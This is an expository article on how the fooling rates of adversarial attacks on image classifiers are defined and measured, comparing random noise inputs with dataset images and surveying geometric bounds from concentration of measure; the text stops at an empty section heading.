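# Fooling rates of adversarial attacks on random inputs and on data points

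## What a fooling rate measures

An adversarial attack tries to make a classifier change its answer by making a small, deliberately chosen change to the input. The classifier may be a neural network that sorts photographs by the object they show, or one that recognizes handwritten digits. The fooling rate of an attack is the fraction of tested inputs on which it succeeds. Researchers use it to compare attacks and to judge how well a network withstands them. They usually quote it as a single percentage, although it depends on the network, the attack, the size of change allowed, and the inputs chosen for the test.

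Most experiments take their inputs from a dataset, such as the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Others draw them at random from the space of all possible inputs, where nearly every point looks like television static. An attack can have quite different fooling rates on the digits and on the static, even when the network and the size of the change are the same.

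### Perturbations, norms and budgets

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A grey MNIST image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score, written f(x) for input x. The attack adds a perturbation δ, a list of the same length as x, and succeeds if f(x + δ) differs from f(x). (A targeted attack is harder because it must reach one particular class chosen beforehand.) A large enough perturbation can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, and the classifier would then be right to change its prediction, so the test is meaningful only if δ is small. The budget, written ε, is the largest size of perturbation the attack may use.

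Two measures of the size of δ are common. The L2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry of the input. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attack shifts all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1. That change has an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning seven pixels from black to white gives a similar L2 norm (√7, or about 2.6) but an L∞ norm of 1, the largest possible. A small L∞ limit therefore allows only faint changes, though to every pixel, while an L2 limit allows the change to be concentrated in a few pixels or spread over all of them.

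A budget should therefore always be stated with its norm. In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) tested a network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Under an iterative attack, the network still labelled 82% of the images correctly with a budget of 0.25 in L2, but only 6% with a budget of 0.25 in L∞. They concluded that L∞ attacks are more dangerous, but part of the gap arises because the L∞ budget allows much larger perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so a perturbation within an L∞ budget of 0.25 can have an L2 norm of up to 0.25 × √3072, or about 13.9, which is some 55 times the L2 budget. Scaling each budget to the average norm of the inputs makes the comparison fairer. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used budgets of 2,000 in L2 and 10 in L∞ on photographs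 whose average norms are about 50,000 and 250, so each budget was about 4% of the corresponding average norm.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. The boundary distance of an input x, written ρ(x), is the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, in the same norm as the budget. For example, a toy classifier might take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and output "high" when their sum exceeds 1 and "low" otherwise. Its decision boundary is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The input (0.2, 0.5) has a sum of 0.7, which must rise by 0.3 to reach the boundary. The smallest change that does this raises both numbers by 0.15, so the boundary distance is 0.15 in L∞ and about 0.21 in L2.

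Nobody can read off a deep network's boundary in this way, so attacks search for it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides these attacks into two groups. Some fix the budget and search within it for the perturbation that most increases the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Others search for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. DeepFool, which Garaev and colleagues used to estimate boundary distances, belongs to the second group. Both problems are usually intractable to solve exactly, so practical attacks approximate the solution.

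### The rate as a probability

Let D be a distribution of inputs. It might be the unknown distribution from which a dataset's photographs come, or uniform noise over all pixel values. If A(x) is the input that attack A produces from x within the budget ε, the fooling rate is

F(A, ε) = Pr [ f(A(x)) ≠ f(x) ], with x drawn from D.

An experimenter estimates this probability by running the attack on a finite list of inputs and dividing the number of changed predictions by the length of the list. Now suppose the attack is perfect, meaning that it finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists within the budget. It then succeeds on exactly those inputs whose boundary distance is at most ε, and its fooling rate is

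Fmax(ε) = Pr [ ρ(x) ≤ ε ], with x drawn from D.

Fmax is the cumulative distribution of boundary distance under D. It never decreases as the budget grows, and it describes the classifier and the inputs independently of any particular attack.

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) gave an early formal version of this quantity, called "adversarial frequency", with distance measured in the L∞ norm. It also defined "adversarial severity", the average distance to the decision boundary among inputs within ε of it, because two networks with the same frequency can differ in how large a perturbation is needed to fool them. In the same year, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined the fooling rate itself as the probability that a perturbation changes the estimated label of an image drawn from a distribution. They were studying universal perturbations,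 where one fixed δ has to work on most images. Both definitions compare the predictions before and after the change, so neither uses the input's true label.

The toy classifier shows how much the fooling rate depends on D. A perfect attack with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can move the sum x₁ + x₂ by up to 0.2 in either direction, so it succeeds on every input whose sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If D is uniform on the unit square, 36% of inputs fall in that band, and the fooling rate is 36%. If D is instead a dataset whose points have both coordinates below 0.2 or both above 0.8, every sum is below 0.4 or above 1.6, and the fooling rate is 0%. A dataset whose points all lie inside the band would have a fooling rate of 100%. Whether random inputs or data points are easier to fool therefore depends on where the boundary runs relative to the data.

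Real attacks are not perfect. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation returns some distance at which it succeeded, and this distance is never less than the true boundary distance. An attack can miss a successful perturbation; it cannot produce one that does not exist. Any measured fooling rate is therefore a lower bound on Fmax for the inputs tested, and the bound may be very loose. Bastani and colleagues measured a small network called LeNet on the MNIST test set, with an L∞ budget of 20 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255:

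- One step along the sign of the loss gradient, the fast gradient sign method, fooled the network on a single image out of 10,000.
- The attack in use since the first papers on adversarial examples, which minimises a mixture of loss and perturbation size, gave a rate of 1.32%.
- Their own attack gave 7.15%. It confines the search to the region around each image on which the network is exactly linear, and there a linear program finds the nearest point that gets the runner-up class as its label.

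The network, images and budget were the same for both attacks. Even the newer attack's rate of 7.15% is only a lower bound, since it ignores everything outside the linear region and all classes but the runner-up. Retraining LeNet on adversarial examples from the older attack mostly taught it to resist that attack's way of searching. The older attack's rate fell from 1.32% to 0.99%, which alone would suggest a more robust network, but the newer attack still succeeded on 6.97% of the images.

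Stronger attacks have narrowed this gap over the past decade but have not closed it. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) record the smallest distance that any attack in a large pool finds for each input, and measure how far a given attack falls short of it. The idea comes from *AttackBench* (2024), which also holds every attack to the same number of queries to the network, because researchers had been reporting that new attacks beat older ones in unequal comparisons. In the L2 norm, ensembles that Scionis and colleagues selected from their pool did at least as well as AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of four attacks, on 12 of 13 models. The smallest distances are only an empirical reference, since a better attack outside the pool could find smaller ones.

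Unlike Fmax, a real attack's rate can fall as its budget grows. This happens when an attack always uses its whole budget in one or two straight steps and overshoots, crossing a region of a different class and coming out on the far side. For reasons like this, *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark of image classifiers, does not accept an attack's probability of success as a measure of the model, because it also depends on the attack and its settings.

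Fooling rates also depend on the perturbation budget ε. A rate at one budget is one point on a curve, and the curves of two models can cross. Dong and colleagues found in 2019 that the order of defences under a given attack could change with the budget, and this is also true of newer models. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε away from the benchmark's usual value, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. Plotting the whole curve also helps detect broken attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attack with no limit on the perturbation can replace the input with an example of another class, so its success rate should eventually reach 100%, and if the curve levels off below that, the attack is faulty.

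### Three ways of counting successes

Papers also differ in what they count as a success. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists incompatible success criteria among the reasons why results for different attacks are hard to compare. The problem arises even when success is measured as a simple fraction. For example, a classifier might get 90 of 100 labelled images right, and an attack might change 60 of its predictions, 55 on images it had right and 5 on images it had wrong. Of those 5 predictions, 3 become correct.

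| Before the attack | After the attack | Images |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 35 |
| right | wrong | 55 |
| wrong | right | 3 |
| wrong | wrong, with a different label | 2 |
| wrong | wrong, with the same label | 5 |

Counting changed predictions gives 55 + 3 + 2 = 60, a fooling rate of 60%. Bastani et al. and Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. count this way, and "fooling rate" has this meaning from here on.

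Counting wrong answers after the attack gives 55 + 2 + 5 = 62, or 62%. RoBIC defines success this way, comparing the final prediction with the true label. The attack had no effect on five of these images, which count only because the classifier already had them wrong.

Among the 90 images that the classifier first got right, the attack succeeds on 55, or 61.1%. Dong and colleagues define the success rate of an untargeted attack this way, but in the same paper they divide by all the images for targeted attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also divides by all the images, for attack success in general. This gives 55% if only the 55 newly wrong answers count as successes.

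Robust accuracy is the fraction of data points that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack, which is 35% in the same table. This excludes the three images that the classifier labels correctly only after the attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of data points on which the classifier is right under every allowed perturbation. Making no change is an allowed perturbation, and the classifier mislabels those three images when they are unchanged. Dong and colleagues' formula for accuracy under attack uses only the final answer and would give 38%. A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound for the same reason that a measured fooling rate is a lower bound.

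Robust accuracy reflects both the errors the attack causes and the errors the classifier makes without it. Suppose a second classifier gets only 60 of the 100 images right and still gets 35 of those right under attack. Its robust accuracy is also 35%, but the attack overturned 25 of its 60 correct answers (41.7%), compared with 55 of 90 for the first classifier. RobustBlack reports success rates because the models it compares start from different accuracies.

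In the example, the three success counts lie within about two points of one another, which is typical of accurate classifiers. The gap between changed predictions and wrong answers cannot exceed the classifier's error rate before the attack. LeNet labels 99.08% of the MNIST test images correctly, so its gap is at most 0.92 points, but a gap of that size would still be large relative to a fooling rate of 1.32%. The ImageNet defences that Dong and colleagues tested had accuracies between 49.0% and 78.0% on unmodified images, so the choice of count could change a result by tens of points.

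### Inputs without a true label

An image whose 784 pixels are independent random values looks like grey static. The classifier still assigns it a digit, because some class always has the highest score. But the static doesn't depict anything, so there is no true label to compare the prediction with. Robust accuracy and two of the three success counts are therefore undefined, because they depend on whether the classifier is right before the attack or wrong after it. Changed predictions can still be counted, since f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) can be checked for any input.

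Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by whether the new prediction has to differ from the old prediction, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the perturbed input. Only the comparison with the old prediction needs no true labels. On photographs, the three definitions usually agree if the classifier was right about the original and the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. Otherwise they can differ, as they do in a case the paper studies, where the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits and the true label of a string is 1 exactly when certain chosen bits are all 1. Random inputs can therefore have true labels when a rule assigns one to every point of the space.

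In the smallest version of their setting, inputs have two bits, the true label is 1 only for 11, and the classifier has learned this rule perfectly. If the attack can flip one bit, it can change the prediction on 11, 10 and 01 but not on 00, so the fooling rate on uniformly random inputs is 75%. Yet the classifier makes no mistakes before or after the attack, because the true label changes along with the prediction. Conversely, a useless classifier that gives the same answer to every input has a fooling rate of 0%, however many bits the attack can flip. On random inputs, then, a fooling rate measures how much of the input space lies close to a decision boundary, and a high rate is not by itself evidence of error.

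The word "random" causes confusion of its own, because it can describe the input, the perturbation or the selection of test cases. A random input comes from a simple distribution over the whole input space, such as uniform or Gaussian noise. A random perturbation is noise added to an input of any kind, a photograph included; it makes a weak attack, since it does not search for the boundary. A random sample of a test set consists of ordinary data points. Dong and colleagues, for instance, picked 1,000 images at random from the ImageNet validation set, and every one of them is a photograph with a label. (The sampling does add some statistical noise: with 1,000 images and a rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points.)

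*Canonical foliations of neural networks* (Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel, 2022), a paper on geometric attacks, describes the fooling rate as the percentage of wrong predictions on "random data points". The 2024 revision, retitled *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations*, describes it as the percentage of predictions that change class, again on "random data points". Only the later definition applies to inputs without labels. In the 2022 version's experiments, the phrase "random data points" covers two different kinds of test. One used 5,000 points drawn at random from a square, which are random inputs. The other used the entire MNIST test set, whose images are neither random inputs nor a random sample of the data.

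### Three meanings of curvature

Explanations of why an attack works better on some inputs than on others often refer to curvature, a word with three meanings in this literature. The curvature of the decision boundary is how sharply the surface between two classes bends. If the surface is flat, the shortest way across is a straight line at right angles to it, and bending changes where the nearest crossing lies. The curvature of the loss is how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the input moves, and it limits how far an attack can move before the gradient computed at its starting point becomes inaccurate. The Fisher information metric measures distance between inputs by how much the model's output probabilities change between them, so a step of fixed Euclidean length can be long in one direction and have no length at all in another. The curvature of this metric describes how these distances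 depart from those of flat space, and this is what Tron and colleagues mean by the "curvature of the data space". A model can have one kind of curvature without another. If the toy classifier turns the sum x₁ + x₂ into a smooth probability, its decision boundary is a straight line, but the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, still curves.

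## Mathematical results on how easily random inputs are flipped

Random inputs come from distributions that mathematicians can write down, so for some classifiers the fooling rate of a perfect attack has an exact formula. Take a classifier whose decision boundary is flat and cuts the input space in half, and give it standard Gaussian inputs, in which every entry is an independent draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A Gaussian cloud looks the same from every direction, so it makes no difference which way the boundary faces. Let the classifier output one class when the first entry, x₁, is positive and the other class when it is negative. The boundary distance in the L2 norm is then |x₁|, and a perfect attack with budget ε flips every input with |x₁| ≤ ε. Its fooling rate is

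Fmax(ε) = Pr [ |x₁| ≤ ε ] = 2Φ(ε) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. With a budget of 1, the rate is 68%.

The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula, but it determines how small a budget of 1 is relative to the input. A Gaussian input in d dimensions has a length of about √d, which is 28 for an input the size of an MNIST image and about 55 for one the size of a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 entries). At the CIFAR-10 size, a perturbation less than 2% as long as the input therefore flips more than two thirds of inputs. The attack flips this many because it changes only x₁, whereas a random perturbation of the same length would typically change x₁ by only about 0.02.

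With the same classifier, the random inputs can be replaced by data that form two clusters, one on each side of the boundary. Each cluster is centred 2 units from the boundary, and x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a cluster. Only 2.3% of data points are within 1 unit of the boundary, because such a point must lie at least two standard deviations from the centre of its cluster, towards the boundary. Clusters closer to the boundary give the opposite result.

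| L2 budget | Random inputs | Clusters centred 2 units away, spread 0.5 | Clusters centred 0.5 units away, spread 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 68.3% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.7% | 100.0% |

The fooling rates on random inputs are the same whatever the data look like, so a theorem about random inputs cannot show how robust a classifier is on data.

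### Why a flat boundary is the best case

A cleverly shaped boundary might seem able to keep more random inputs at a safe distance. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality rules this out. Isoperimetric inequalities limit how slowly a set can grow when its border moves outward. The oldest concerns areas in the plane, where discs grow most slowly. For Gaussian probability, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains, the slowest-growing sets are half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let A be any set of inputs, write its probability as Φ(a), and let A_ε be the set of all points within an L2 distance ε of A. Then

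Pr [ A_ε ] ≥ Φ(a + ε),

with equality when A is a half-space.

Suppose a classifier divides Gaussian inputs into two classes, A and B, each with probability 1/2. Since Φ(0) = 1/2, the enlarged set A_ε has probability at least Φ(ε). The points of B that lie within ε of A, which a perfect attack can flip, therefore have probability at least Φ(ε) − 1/2. The same bound holds for the points of A that lie within ε of B. The total is at least 2Φ(ε) − 1, which equals the rate for the flat boundary. A perfect attack with a budget of 1 therefore has a fooling rate of at least 68% against any classifier with two equally likely classes.

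Other boundaries can make random inputs much easier to flip. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, consider a checkerboard in d dimensions, with cells of side 1 that alternate between two classes. An input is easy to flip if any one of its coordinates is close to a side of its cell, and when there are many coordinates, at least one nearly always is. They show that the fooling rate with a budget of ε is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^d. In 100 dimensions with a budget of 0.05, the fooling rate is at least 99.4%, compared with 4.0% for a flat boundary.

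Adding classes also raises the minimum. Fawzi and colleagues apply the inequality to each class in turn, with the other classes combined as the set A. For ten equally likely classes and a budget of 1, their bound is 88.7%.

The inequality also applies to a classifier's mistakes. Suppose that random inputs have true labels and that a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. The set of errors then has probability 0.01 = Φ(−2.33). With a budget of 3, an attack can reach an error from at least Φ(−2.33 + 3) = Φ(0.67), or 75%, of inputs. A budget of 2.33 is enough for half of all inputs, and 4.65 is enough for 99%. In 3,072 dimensions, 4.65 is only about 8% of the length of a typical input. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set with a moderate share of the probability lies close to almost all other points.

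The minimum fooling rate depends heavily on that share. If a classifier with two classes assigns one of them to 1% of random inputs, the minimum at a budget of 3 is again about 75%. If it assigns that class to one random input in a million, the minimum drops to 4%, and if it gives every input the same label, no perturbation can change the label. The high guaranteed rates therefore apply to classifiers that spread random inputs over several classes, and a network trained only on photographs may not do so.

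### Uniform bits and uniform pixels

Diochnos and colleagues proved similar bounds for uniformly random strings of n bits, measuring a perturbation by the number of bits it flips. They count an attack as successful if it reaches a string that the classifier mislabels, so their theorem requires the classifier to make some errors. It assumes nothing else about the classifier or the task. Here the slowest-growing sets are Hamming balls, such as all strings with fewer than k ones. The number of ones in a random string varies around n/2 with a standard deviation of √n/2, and each flip changes it by one, so for large n the calculation reduces to the Gaussian one. If the classifier starts with an error rate of 1%, an attack that flips about 1.17√n bits can raise it to 50%, and one that flips 2.34√n bits can raise it to 99%. For a string of 10,000 bits, these are 117 and 234 flips. For bounds that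 hold at every n, the constants rise to 1.52 and 3.04.

The fooling rate behaves in the same way. For example, if an attack can flip up to √n/2 bits of an n-bit string, or 50 bits out of 10,000, it can change the output of a classifier that determines whether the string has more ones than zeros for about 68% of random strings. Diochnos and colleagues caution that their bounds, and the others known at the time, do not cover the distributions that produce images or speech.

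Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, came closer to images by taking inputs from the cube in which each of n pixels has a value between 0 and 1. They also allow inputs that are not uniform. Each class has its own probability density, and U denotes the greatest value that this density reaches. For uniform inputs U is 1, and it rises as the class crowds into a smaller part of the cube. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. The other labels then fill at least half, and an isoperimetric inequality for the cube limits the volume that lies further than ε from them to 1 − Φ(√(2π) ε). A class with density at most U can place no more than U times this volume's worth of probability there. A random member of the class is therefore either misclassified or within ε of a different label with probability at least

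1 − U · [ 1 − Φ(√(2π) ε) ].

(Shafahi and colleagues also print a simplified version of the bound. It contains exp(−2πε²) where this inequality yields only exp(−πε²), so it is slightly too strong.)

For uniform inputs and an L2 budget of 1, the probability is at least 99.4%. This budget is small, since two uniformly random images with 3,072 entries are typically about 22.6 apart. If the class instead fills only a cube with sides half as long, its density is 2 to the power of 3,072, and the bound stays below zero until the budget reaches about 26. The guarantee is then worthless, because an attack could replace the whole image with another random one using a smaller budget. Photographs are much more restricted than this, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

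The same paper has two related theorems. On the surface of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, an attack that can move an input by 5% of the radius succeeds on at least 98.7% of uniformly random inputs from a class that covers no more than half the sphere. An attack that can instead set pixels to any value succeeds on about 96% by changing 111 of the 3,072. All these results assume that the classifier labels every point of the space. Shafahi and colleagues note that the results would not apply to a classifier that answers "don't know" over most of the cube, although an attacker could then degrade the classifier by pushing images into that region.

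In the L∞ norm the guarantee is much weaker, because the fooling rate depends on how many pixels the classifier uses. A classifier that checks only whether a single pixel is brighter than 1/2 has a fooling rate of 2ε on uniform inputs, or 6.3% at ε = 8/255, a common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10. Applying the cube inequality to both classes gives a minimum of 2Φ(√(2π) ε) − 1, which is also 6.3%, so the bound cannot be improved here. If a classifier instead compares the average brightness of all 3,072 pixels with 1/2, shifting every pixel by 8/255 moves that average by about six standard deviations and flips practically every uniform image. For two equally likely classes, geometry alone therefore guarantees only that the fooling rate on random inputs is between about 6% and 100% at this budget.

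### Errors on two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which the random inputs themselves are the data. Half the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point comes from. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no mistakes among 20 million new ones. A gradient-based search restricted to the inner sphere still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the nearest two of 10,000 points sampled from the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

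Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were close to this limit wherever errors were frequent enough to count. On this task, a network can become substantially more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors.

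The limit does not constrain a classifier that makes no mistakes. A classifier that compares the input's length with 1.15 is right on every point of both spheres, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes any of its answers on them. Networks can learn something close to this rule. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network, whose output depends on a weighted sum of squares, on an unlimited supply of points, and it reached a perfect solution. When they trained it on only a million points, it still made some errors, but too few to appear in a test on 20 million points.

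*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses a different method to build a nearly perfect robust classifier. In high dimensions, almost every pair of points on the inner sphere is about √2 apart, while pairs on the outer sphere are further apart. Linking all pairs closer than a threshold just above √2 therefore connects the inner points to one another and leaves the outer ones isolated. The distances are predictable enough to separate the classes because of concentration of measure, which also puts errors close to all points in the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues.

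### Networks with random weights

The theorems so far hold for any classifier and average over random inputs. Other theorems fix one input and make the network's weights random, as they are before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) credits the first such result to Daniely and Shacham, who proved that fully connected networks of constant depth have adversarial examples if every layer is narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues, and then Bartlett and colleagues, replaced that condition with a much milder one, and Bartlett and colleagues also showed that a single gradient step finds such an example. Montanari and Wu removed the condition on widths. In these results the perturbation needed is about 1/√d of the input's length, the same scaling as in the Gaussian example.

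Daniely extends these results to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. His proof shows why a fixed input behaves like a random one. Initial weights usually have no preferred direction, so rotating the input has the same statistical effect as drawing new weights. A random network's behaviour at a fixed input therefore has the same distribution as its behaviour at a random rotation of that input. Suppose the network has a single output whose sign gives the class, and that negating the input negates the output, as happens with certain activation functions. Each sign then covers half of all rotations. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations implies that nearly all of them lie close to one with the opposite sign, so some small rotation of the input very likely flips the class.

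The guarantee holds for both photographs and random noise, but its constants are loose. For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, Daniely's formula gives a 95% chance that a successful perturbation exists within about 20% of the input's length. For convolutional networks, d is the number of channels (values stored at each position), and the guaranteed distance also depends on the input's structure. With 64 channels and 64 positions, the formula without its constants gives about 1/8 of the input's length when every position holds the same pattern, and about 1/64 when the input is random. These are upper limits on the boundary distance, so they do not prove that structured inputs are harder to flip. A colour photograph has only three channels, too few for a useful guarantee at the first layer of a convolutional network.

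The argument relies on a symmetry that training destroys, because weights adapted to data have preferred directions. Daniely's theorem does not extend to trained networks, but he cites separate proofs that adversarial examples exist in trained two-layer networks.

### Measuring concentration in image datasets

To apply these results to photographs, researchers need to know whether photographs are spread out the way random inputs are. Fawzi and colleagues model images as the output of a generator, a network that turns a random Gaussian vector into an image. They assume that the generator is smooth, so that a small change in the vector changes the image only a little. Because each vector produces an image, a classifier of images also classifies the vectors, and the isoperimetric inequality applies to it. If a unit step in the vector changes the image by at most L, and no class takes up more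 than half the images, then a change of size 2L can flip at least 83% of generated images.

Their experiments compared this limit with real networks, using a generator trained on CIFAR-10. By the theorem, at least a quarter of images must change class under some perturbation no longer than 10% of the typical image's length. A Wide ResNet, among the most accurate designs in 2018, reached that rate at 0.02%, 500 times below the limit. A version trained to resist attacks reached it at 0.2%, 50 times below. Fawzi and colleagues note that the limit may be too large because they estimated the generator's smoothness cautiously. When they measured perturbations of the Gaussian vector instead, where smoothness plays no part, the limit was only about four to five times the measured values.

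The theorem also implies that if human vision is a classifier that small perturbations cannot fool, then natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input. Fawzi and colleagues see this as a reason to model natural images with low-dimensional or non-smooth generators.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates directly from images how slowly a set can grow under the distribution of a given dataset. Among all sets with probability at least α, h is the smallest probability that a set can have after it is enlarged by ε. Any classifier with an error rate of at least α is vulnerable to attack on at least a share h of inputs, so its robust accuracy is at most 1 − h. Nobody can search all possible sets, and a dataset is only a sample from its distribution, so the paper introduces an estimate of h, proves that it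 converges to the true value, and applies it to image benchmarks in both L∞ and L2.

Two later papers change which sets the search covers. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches half-spaces, the sets that grow most slowly under a Gaussian. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds a condition on how uncertain the labels in the set are, so that the set resembles the errors a classifier might make. Apart from sampling error, a restricted search can only overestimate how concentrated the data are, because a set it leaves out might grow more slowly.

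Gilmer and colleagues had already found such a half-space for MNIST. They aligned it with one of the directions in which the digits vary most and placed it so that it contained 1% of the images. Test images were on average 6.59 away from it in L2 distance. A plain convolutional network they trained misclassified 0.7% of images, yet the average distance to its nearest error was 1.3, about a fifth as far. No theorem based only on the error rate and the geometry of MNIST could therefore explain why the network's errors were so close. They also tried a half-space along a direction in which digits hardly vary, which contained only 0.01% of the images but was on average 0.084 away. The distance to an error on MNIST thus depends heavily on the direction in which the error region lies, unlike on a sphere, where all directions are equivalent.

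Shafahi and colleagues tested whether the number of dimensions matters in itself. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and proved that this does not change the fundamental limit if the perturbation budget grows with the length of the image. Networks trained to resist attacks behaved accordingly, with each doubling of the width and height doubling the perturbation needed to fool them. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which are almost the same size and also fall into ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class over more of the space and lowers U. But they could not measure U for real images, and photographs are also harder to classify, so the comparison cannot isolate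 the effect of concentration.

A class that occupies very little of the input space is an advantage to the defender. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists for a task, then at least one class must put most of its probability into a very small part of the input space. (Such papers call the data "concentrated", which is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure, where every sizeable set is close to almost every point.) For example, suppose a classifier assigns a class to at most half of all Gaussian inputs, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 5, or 9% of a typical input's length in 3,072 dimensions. By the isoperimetric inequality, the probability that a random input falls in that class and withstands the attack is at most Φ(−5), about one in 3.5 million. The data points can still all lie in the region that withstands it, as they would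 if the clusters in the opening example were tight and more than 5 units from the boundary. It is therefore mathematically possible for one classifier, at one budget, to have a fooling rate of nearly 100% on noise and nearly 0% on data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly presents the sphere bounds as a warning about geometry and expresses doubt that they explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

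Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the regions of input space that a trained network assigns to each class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled these regions by starting from uniform noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for the photographs of a class. The sampling method probably contributes to the first number, because uniform noise already varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions and each sample stops moving once it crosses the confidence threshold. A second estimation method, which tends to underestimate, gave at least 500 dimensions for the network's class regions and about 20 for the photographs.

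Salvatore and colleagues then calculated how far a uniformly random input lies from an ellipsoid, as a simple stand-in for a class region. In a space of D dimensions, the average squared distance to an ellipsoid of d dimensions is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. With D = 3,072 and radii chosen to match the estimated volume of a real class region, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The distance itself falls from about 22 to 7. Even 7 is four times the greatest L2 length, 1.74, that a perturbation can have within the L∞ budget of 8/255 that they use for attacks. The ellipsoid explains why random inputs lie closer to a class region with more dimensions, but not why so small a budget succeeds. Their evidence on that point is a correlation across 18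 networks, in which robust accuracy was lower where the class regions had more dimensions.

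## How an attack can use the curvature of the input space

Unlike a perfect attack, a real one has to choose a direction using quantities it can compute at the input, usually the gradient of the loss. In *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) proposed using the direction in which a short step changes the network's output probabilities the most. Finding this direction requires a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and that measure makes the input space curved.

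### Measuring a step by its effect on the output

For an input x, let p₁(x), …, p_C(x) be the probabilities that the network gives to its C classes. Zhao and colleagues compare the probabilities before and after a step v with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(v) = Σ pᵢ(x) · log [ pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x + v) ],

where the sum runs over the classes. D is zero if the step leaves every probability unchanged and positive otherwise. For a short step it has a simple approximation. The first-order terms add up to −Σ pᵢ ∇log pᵢ · v, which equals −Σ ∇pᵢ · v. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and these terms vanish. The second-order terms remain:

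D(v) ≈ ½ vᵀGv, with G = Σ pᵢ (∇log pᵢ)(∇log pᵢ)ᵀ.

G is the Fisher information matrix of the input. It has one row and one column for each entry of x, and it varies with x. The quantity vᵀGv is the average squared change in log pᵢ that v causes to first order, with each class weighted by its probability. The length of the step v under the Fisher information metric is the square root of vᵀGv, and the length of a longer path is the sum of the lengths of its short pieces.

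Papers on adversarial examples also use the term "Fisher information" for a different matrix. *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (Martin and Elster, 2019) expands the same divergence in the network's weights, with the input held fixed. The resulting matrix shows how well an input fits what the network has learned, and the paper uses it to detect attacks.

### The one-step spectral attack

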